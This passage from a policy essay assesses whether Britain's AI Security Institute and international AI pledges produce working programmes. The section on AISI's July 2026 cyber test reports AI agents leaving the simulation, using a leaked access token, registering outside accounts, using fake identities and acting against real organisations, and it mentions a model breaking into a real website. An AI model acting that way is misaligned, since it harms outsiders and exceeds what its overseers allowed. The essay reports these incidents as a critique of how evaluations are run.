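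Outside testing matters most when a company is less careful, or has more to lose by stopping a bad model. A skeptic can reasonably ask why taxpayers should fund testers if companies are able and willing to stop such models themselves. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and it could have chosen differently at each step, so its one good decision is not much reassurance about xAI or about OpenAI's next model.

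### When AISI's own test went wrong

Testing can also create risks. On 25 July 2026, AISI began a cyber evaluation in which it disabled the models' cyber safeguards and gave the models live internet access so that the AI agents could download tools as a human attacker would. The agents were instructed to attack a simulated network and leave certain systems alone, but nobody had explicitly told them what they were allowed to do on the open internet (OpenAI, 2026).

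In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the simulation and took unauthorised action online that targeted real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token, a kind of digital key, that another company's agent had left where anyone could find it. It also registered accounts with outside internet services.

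AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August.

The institute described the agents' conduct as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". That is partly fair, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended in coding tasks, and AISI's test showed what this tendency could lead to. But a test should reveal dangerous behaviour without exposing outsiders to it, and AISI had chosen to allow internet access and written instructions that left a gap.

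Public testers are not unusually careless. Irregular, a private company, reported a similar incident that summer, in which it accidentally connected a test to the internet and an OpenAI model broke into a real website. Both incidents suggest that testing advanced models safely takes not only clever researchers but also people who write clear rules, monitor the network and tell those affected when something goes wrong. Some of these people would count as operations or policy staff, and cutting their jobs could make future tests more dangerous.

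### The letter to the prime minister

AISI is also supposed to inform government decisions, and a letter from its directors to Prime Minister Andy Burnham offers an unusually public test of whether it does (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The four-page letter is dated 29 November 2026, and the government published it the next day.

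The directors warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far this would go, but one possibility was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. They believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports.

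Burnham quoted the letter when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He also proposed the Manchester Compact, offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. When Byrne asked about the companies, Burnham said that his intervention had "come from the AI Security Institute", among others. He credited Rishi Sunak with creating the institute and called it "a global asset".

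This is strong evidence that the prime minister listens to AISI. Four months earlier, in July, the new government had broken up DSIT and moved AISI into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko worried at the time that the reorganisation would make AISI lose momentum, since three generations of frontier models can appear in 12 months.

It is less clear whether the letter itself changed his mind. It arrived a day before he spoke, and he said he had taken considerable advice before his appearance. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter was dated. Byrne pointed out that the four principles echoed a report that MPs had published two weeks earlier. The letter looks more like part of a planned announcement than the cause of it.

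AISI may have influenced Burnham earlier and more gradually, through private briefings. In that case, the letter publicly recorded advice he had already accepted. The letter also let him make an alarming claim without relying only on company executives, who have products to sell. AISI has its own interest in warning of danger, because worried ministers may give it more money, though the extra £120 million came a month before the letter.

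The letter has so far had little effect on binding policy. A committee and a proposed international agreement may lead to decisions, but neither yet requires developers to do anything. Burnham also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government had introduced a year earlier, but it would tighten rules for essential services and data centres, not for the development of frontier models. The letter is evidence that someone in power pays attention to AISI's staff, though critics can still complain that this attention leads to more meetings instead of rules.

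### How other public bodies compare

In the US, CAISI has done useful work, apparently with much less money than AISI. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, which also received $10 million from the fund for upgrading government technology that Paul Winfree mentioned. Together that was about £16 million, a quarter of AISI's annual budget. CAISI may have more now, and it can draw on experts elsewhere in the US government.

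CAISI cannot force developers to cooperate, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which can restrict exports. Anthropic learned in June 2026 how powerful that authority is. An American company might therefore take a request from CAISI more seriously than the same request from Britain's AISI, even if AISI's testers are equally good.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the European Commission. The Commission can fine developers, demand information from them, evaluate their models, and require them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers took effect only in August 2026, so it is too soon to judge how well the Commission uses them. The office's main product so far is the code of practice, which it helped to organise.

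The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 expert members who serve in a personal capacity. They summarise research once a year and do not tell governments what to do. The panel covers AI's opportunities as well as its risks, but the International AI Safety Report covers much of the same research. The criticism that there are too many reports on AI is stronger against the panel than against AISI, though the panel can reach countries that had little say in the earlier report.

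| Body | Resources | Power over developers | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | None; tests by agreement | Stronger safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic; free testing software |
| CAISI | Up to $20 million for its predecessor in 2024 | None of its own; its parent department controls exports | Fixed flaws in ChatGPT Agent; stronger safeguards at Anthropic |
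| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand information, restrict models and seek fines through the Commission | Code of practice |
| UN scientific panel | 40 expert members | None | Yearly summary of research |

These figures show that expertise and power are in different places. AISI has extensive access to technical details when companies cooperate, but it is the AI Office that has legal authority over those that do not. The figures do not show which body is the best value, because a regulator's total staff is not comparable with a laboratory's count of technical staff, and an annual report does not cost the same as a cyber range.

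Another weakness of the evidence on results is that almost all of it comes from the institutes, their governments or the companies they test. Public auditors such as Britain's National Audit Office and the US Government Accountability Office could help, because they examine whether public programmes give value for money. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) covers how departments use AI in their own work, so it does not show whether AISI gives value for money. An auditor of AISI would need to know how much each team costs, how many of its findings led to a fix, and how many of the fixed faults the developer already knew about.

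## How to tell a working programme from a declaration

The Ada Lovelace Institute complained in May 2026 that policymakers were busy writing AI principles, frameworks and voluntary commitments but paid far less attention to whether any of them worked (Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*). The institute was writing about AI in public services, but governments do the same with frontier AI.

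Seven questions help to show whether an announcement has a working programme behind it:

1. Could the government break the promise in a way that outsiders would see?
2. Does the promise have a date and a responsible body?
3. Is the money new, and has the government broken it down by function?
4. Does the body have access or powers that a company cannot withdraw?
5. Does the body publish unfavourable results?
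6. Did someone change a decision that would otherwise have stood?
7. Did the work survive a change of government?

A government can fake a pass on any of them, so it helps to know what a fake would look like.

### Costly signals

The tests look for costly signals, which an insincere government would find too expensive to imitate, rather than cheap talk. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts these signals by when the cost falls and whether it depends on what the government does next. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the same four types to AI:

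- Sunk costs fall at once and the government never gets them back. Building a testing laboratory is an example.
- Tied-hands costs fall later, and only if the government breaks its word. A public promise to test models belongs here, because the price of breaking it is embarrassment.
- Instalment costs fall later whatever happens, like the salaries of inspectors over the next ten years.
- Reducible costs fall at once, but the government can recover them by keeping its word. It might pay £50 million into a joint fund, for instance, and get the money back when its promised law takes effect.

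Quek ran experiments to see which signals people believe. For the first three types, a low-cost signal was no more convincing than a free one, and credibility rose sharply only when the cost was high. Reducible costs made a signal more believable even when they were low. The experiments measured what participants believed, not whether real governments kept their promises. Still, they suggest that making a declaration slightly more costly would not make it more convincing.

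A calculation shows how much difference the cost can make. All the figures in it are invented for illustration. Suppose that 30% of governments are serious about AI safety, and that 95% of serious governments and 80% of unserious ones would sign a declaration. The probability that a government is serious, given that it has signed, is:

(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.285 ÷ 0.845 ≈ 34%

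Now suppose that 60% of serious governments and 10% of unserious ones would create a funded body with legal powers. For a government that has created one, the probability is:

(0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.18 ÷ 0.25 = 72%

The table shows the same results for 1,000 imaginary governments and adds two cases. The row for governments that both sign and create the body assumes that, within each kind of government, signing does not change how likely a government is to create the body.

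| What the government does | Serious (of 300) | Unserious (of 700) | Share who are serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the declaration | 285 | 560 | 34% |
| Creates a funded body with legal powers | 180 | 70 | 72% |
| Does both | 171 | 56 | 75% |
| Refuses to sign | 15 | 140 | 10% |

Once a government has created the body, signing adds only three percentage points. Refusing to sign is stronger evidence than signing, at least if governments refuse because they are unserious. But Britain said it refused in Paris in February 2025 partly because the text was too vague, and the example doesn't account for refusals of that kind.

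The 72% also depends on few unserious governments creating such a body. If 40% of them would, perhaps because they could leave it weak, the figure falls to 39%.

### Breakable promises, dates and responsible bodies

A promise is specific enough to be broken if people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether the government had kept it. Wang and colleagues, who scored the 2023 White House commitments, recommend that a commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show it had been met. They also want governments to match commitments to the work each company does. The White House had, for example, asked some firms that mostly don't develop models to protect model weights.

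In the Paris Call, which the Government of the Netherlands published as the Paris Declaration, developers are "committed to working on a clear governance structure". A company could claim to have complied after holding one meeting on the subject.

A government can make a promise that looks breakable by promising what it already does. For example, one with 20 model testers could promise to employ at least 15. Readers can detect this by comparing the promise with what the government was doing the day before it signed.

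A date in a pledge is evidence of a working programme if it is a deadline for a result and a named body has to answer for missing it. Governments can fake this by setting a date for a meeting or a strategy paper, or by giving the job to a committee with no staff.

When a pledge has no deadline, no one can point to the day the government broke it, as Britain's plans for an AI law show. The government told MPs that it would "shortly" consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and would put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By August 2026 ministers had retreated a long way. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was defending voluntary testing and would say only that he did not rule out legislation (eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid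 Agent Security Incidents* (2026)).

### New money

A spending pledge passes the test if the government shows how much it adds to existing plans and what each part will pay for. The usual ways to inflate the figure are to announce old money again, add several years together, or combine safety with something more expensive. Suppose a minister announces £100 million for AI safety over four years, but £60 million of it was already in the budget. The new money is £10 million a year. If half of that goes on cyber defence and the rest on testing models, testing gets an extra £5 million a year, a twentieth of the headline figure.

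The Prime Minister's Office said its £500 million package came "on top of £200m at the last Spending Review", but nobody could work out AISI's share from those figures. The chancellor's separate figure of £120 million for the institute was much more useful.

### Access that a company cannot withdraw

To pass the access test, a body needs a legal right to demand a model and penalties large enough to make a developer comply. AISI has neither. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). A few days earlier, MPs had warned that the UK "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to advanced AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*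 (2026).

Two months later, Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*), and it did so again later that month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). When the White House relented in October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called it "a big win for the UK". But AISI still had no secure right to access. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) describes its earlier access as a system of patronage that depended on the goodwill of American companies and perhaps of their government.

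The problem also exists outside Britain. The American think tank CNAS (2025) expected voluntary information-sharing between AI companies and the US government to fall short as transparency becomes more costly for the companies.

A government could appear to pass this test by writing the body into law without giving it any power over developers. Britain's plan to put AISI on a statutory footing might have done that, since its stated aim was to strengthen AISI's "voluntary collaboration role". A government could also create powers that it cannot use. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee point out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the US or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Britain could probably demand models only as a condition of selling them in the country.

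Fines can also deter less if AI makes its owners vastly richer, because a penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to them when it falls due. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls this the power shift problem. A fine set as a percentage of turnover, as in the EU, is less exposed to it than California's fixed maximum of $1 million.

### Unfavourable results

A body passes the publication test if it names models, reports findings that embarrass their developers or its own ministers, and sets publication dates before it knows the results. It could fake openness by publishing only averages, or by withholding results until a model is obsolete.

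AISI does fairly well. It found every system it tested vulnerable and said so in its first trends report, although Computer Weekly gave its article the more positive headline *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. In its November letter to the prime minister, AISI said current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times. It also disclosed its own failed cyber evaluation of July 2026, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake identities.

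Anthropic withheld the successor to Mythos 5 from AISI less than two months after that evaluation. The company gave no reason and did not link the two events (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026)), and White House pressure that month is another possible explanation. But any tester that relies on goodwill for access has to wonder whether it will be denied the next model after a harsh report, which gives even an honest institute a reason to be lenient.

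AISI has been slower to answer to Parliament. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director, Byrne (2026) complained that MPs had asked in July to meet the institute and heard nothing definite until September, when it offered a date on which they would be away.

### Changed decisions

The strongest evidence that a decision changed is a dated record of the original plan, followed by a finding and then a different action. For example, a developer might plan to release a model on 1 March, receive a test report on 20 February that identifies a fault, and delay the release until it has fixed the fault.

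Officials can fake evidence of a programme's effect by taking credit for something that was going to happen anyway. Companies can fake it too, by submitting a version with obvious flaws and then announcing how much they learned from the testers. The faults that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed after government tests are therefore better evidence than AISI's letter to Andy Burnham, who was already preparing his announcement when it arrived.

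### Changes of government

Promises usually depend on the people who made them. Standard signalling theory treats a government's character as fixed, but ministers leave or change their minds. Patell and Guest, who studied how the US could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, call this the type shift problem. Because of it, even a sincere signal can be a bad guide to what the next government will do.

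A programme counts as working if a government of another party keeps its staff, budget and main task. A new government could fake continuity by keeping the name and ending the work, and a change of name may mean very little. The UK's AISI began under the Conservatives. Labour renamed it and narrowed its remit but kept it testing models, and a ministerial statement to Parliament promised that it would test them "wherever they come from, open or closed". It then survived a change of prime minister in 2026. The American institute also survived a change of president, though it was renamed.

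### Four cases compared

The table applies the tests to three texts and one institution.

| Test | Call for Control | Paris Call (Paris Declaration) | Seoul company commitments | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible breach | No: leaders mostly call on others to act | Partly: whistleblower channels and a shared repository | Partly: frameworks are visible, their use much less so | Partly: the press revealed the loss of access |
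| Date and responsible body | No | No date; no body named to report on progress | Yes: February 2025, and each company for itself | Partly: a named institute, with few public deadlines |
| New money, by function | None | None | None | Partly: a public total, but no breakdown |
| Access or powers a company cannot withdraw | No, though leaders want mandatory testing | No | No | No |
| Unfavourable results | None to publish | Promised, if "non-sensitive" | Partly: companies choose what to withhold | Mostly yes |
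| Changed decision | None known | Too early | Perhaps: some companies wrote frameworks | Yes on safeguards; not shown on releases |
| Change of government | Too early | Too early | Partly: companies later weakened key promises | Yes |

Some of these judgements could go the other way. The whistleblower promise that governments made in Paris in November 2026 specifies who must act, so one could argue it is fully breakable. But it sets no deadline, so a government that has opened no reporting channel by 2030 can still say it intends to. The Seoul companies had a deadline, so it is clear that some of them missed it.

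AISI's access to models can end quickly, as the events of September 2026 showed, and its 2025 agreement with Google DeepMind is voluntary, though it runs for three years. These facts justify a result on access that may look harsh for an institute whose testers have worked with more than 30 models. It is unclear how much AISI has conceded by being polite to companies.

The last column also has an unfair advantage, because most of the tests, such as having a budget, suit an institute better than a declaration. A weak text can still be a good start, as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was, but its members had set a target date for negotiating limits on CFCs. The leaders who signed the Call for Control, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, only asked UN members to "explore" an institution. If they agree a date for negotiations, their text will deserve a better mark.

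Adding up the marks would be a mistake, because a body with legal powers and a poor website is probably worth more than one that publishes excellent reports but to which companies can refuse access.

### What the tests miss

Some of the best work may have to stay secret. If testers find a way to get instructions for a biological weapon out of a popular model, they should tell the developer but not the public. An institute that did little else would fail the publication test even though it was doing what taxpayers want. It could still publish how many serious faults it found and let an auditor with security clearance check the unpublished findings.

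Prevented harms leave no record either. A company may test its model more carefully if it expects AISI to examine it, and AISI would then find fewer faults. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether AISI found few faults for this reason or because it was lazy or its test was easy.

Activity counts can look like results when they are not. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript Byrne published. The rise could mean more attacks, better detection, or more willingness to report, so a government could cite it as proof either that its reporting system works or that its defences have failed.

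A programme can also pass the tests and be unwise. A serious government can spend new money and use real powers, and still make many decisions worse.

### Records that would settle the dispute

Much of the argument about idle staff and empty pledges continues because nobody has published fairly ordinary records. The most useful would be:

- A log of findings. For each serious fault, it would give the date, the model, the severity, the developer's response, and whether the developer already knew. Parliament offers a precedent for the deadline: the government has two months to answer the recommendations in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Developers could have the same, with sensitive entries held back until they have fixed the fault.
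- A log of access, showing when AISI asked for each model, when it got it, which version it received and how long it had before release. Refusals would go in too.
- Spending and staff by function, so that critics could see how many people test models and how many write policy.
- Notes of decisions, recording what ministers or developers planned before they received a finding and what they did afterwards.
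- A baseline for each pledge, in which signatories list what they already do on the day they sign.
- A register of serious incidents. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the absence of mandatory reporting among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework.

The findings log would be the best test of the claim that AISI's work is idle. If developers fixed most of the serious faults and had not known about them before AISI's reports, the claim would be very hard to defend. If they already knew about nearly all of them, or ignored the reports, the critics would have a strong case. The baseline would be the best test of the claim that the pledges are empty.

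AISI could publish its staff numbers immediately. To publish the findings log, it would need the companies' agreement or a law, since much of the information belongs to the companies.

### What to check in the Manchester Compact

The Manchester Compact is a good subject for the tests because nobody has written it yet. Burnham hopes to agree it during Britain's G20 presidency, which leads up to a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Barker warns that Burnham's timetable could change dramatically, judging by his first months in office.

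The first thing to check is the detail of new international standards, which AISI is due to publish before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. If the standards include measurable limits, such as how much help a model may give an amateur with a dangerous experiment, later negotiators will have something specific to accept or reject. If they are another list of principles, a year of diplomacy is unlikely to make them precise.

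Burnham's four guardrails will need different amounts of work. Developers are supposed to be "quick to report incidents", so the final text should specify a number of hours and who receives the report. Ministers have already put a similar rule in their cyber security bill, which would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham also told MPs that independent experts might be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". It matters whether the final text keeps the word "potentially", who chooses and pays the experts, and whether a company can censor their reports. The guardrail that people can step in when AI goes wrong needs a named person with the authority to do so. The remaining guardrail, that the public can be confident AI is a force for good, seems too vague for anyone to break.

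Who signs will matter too. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the US and China on board. Both have signed AI texts before, but mostly undemanding ones, so their signatures would mean more if the text still included the reporting deadline and the independent checks. If Britain has to drop these to get their signatures, the compact will look much like the New Delhi Declaration. A smaller group that agreed to firm rules and a date for negotiating a binding convention might achieve more. The business committee is already collecting evidence on such a convention.

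Britain can also pass some of the tests on its own. By November 2027 its government could give AISI a legal right to examine models sold in the UK, require developers to report incidents, and publish the institute's spending by function. If it has done none of these by then, other governments will have good reason to doubt its commitment to the rules it is asking them to accept.
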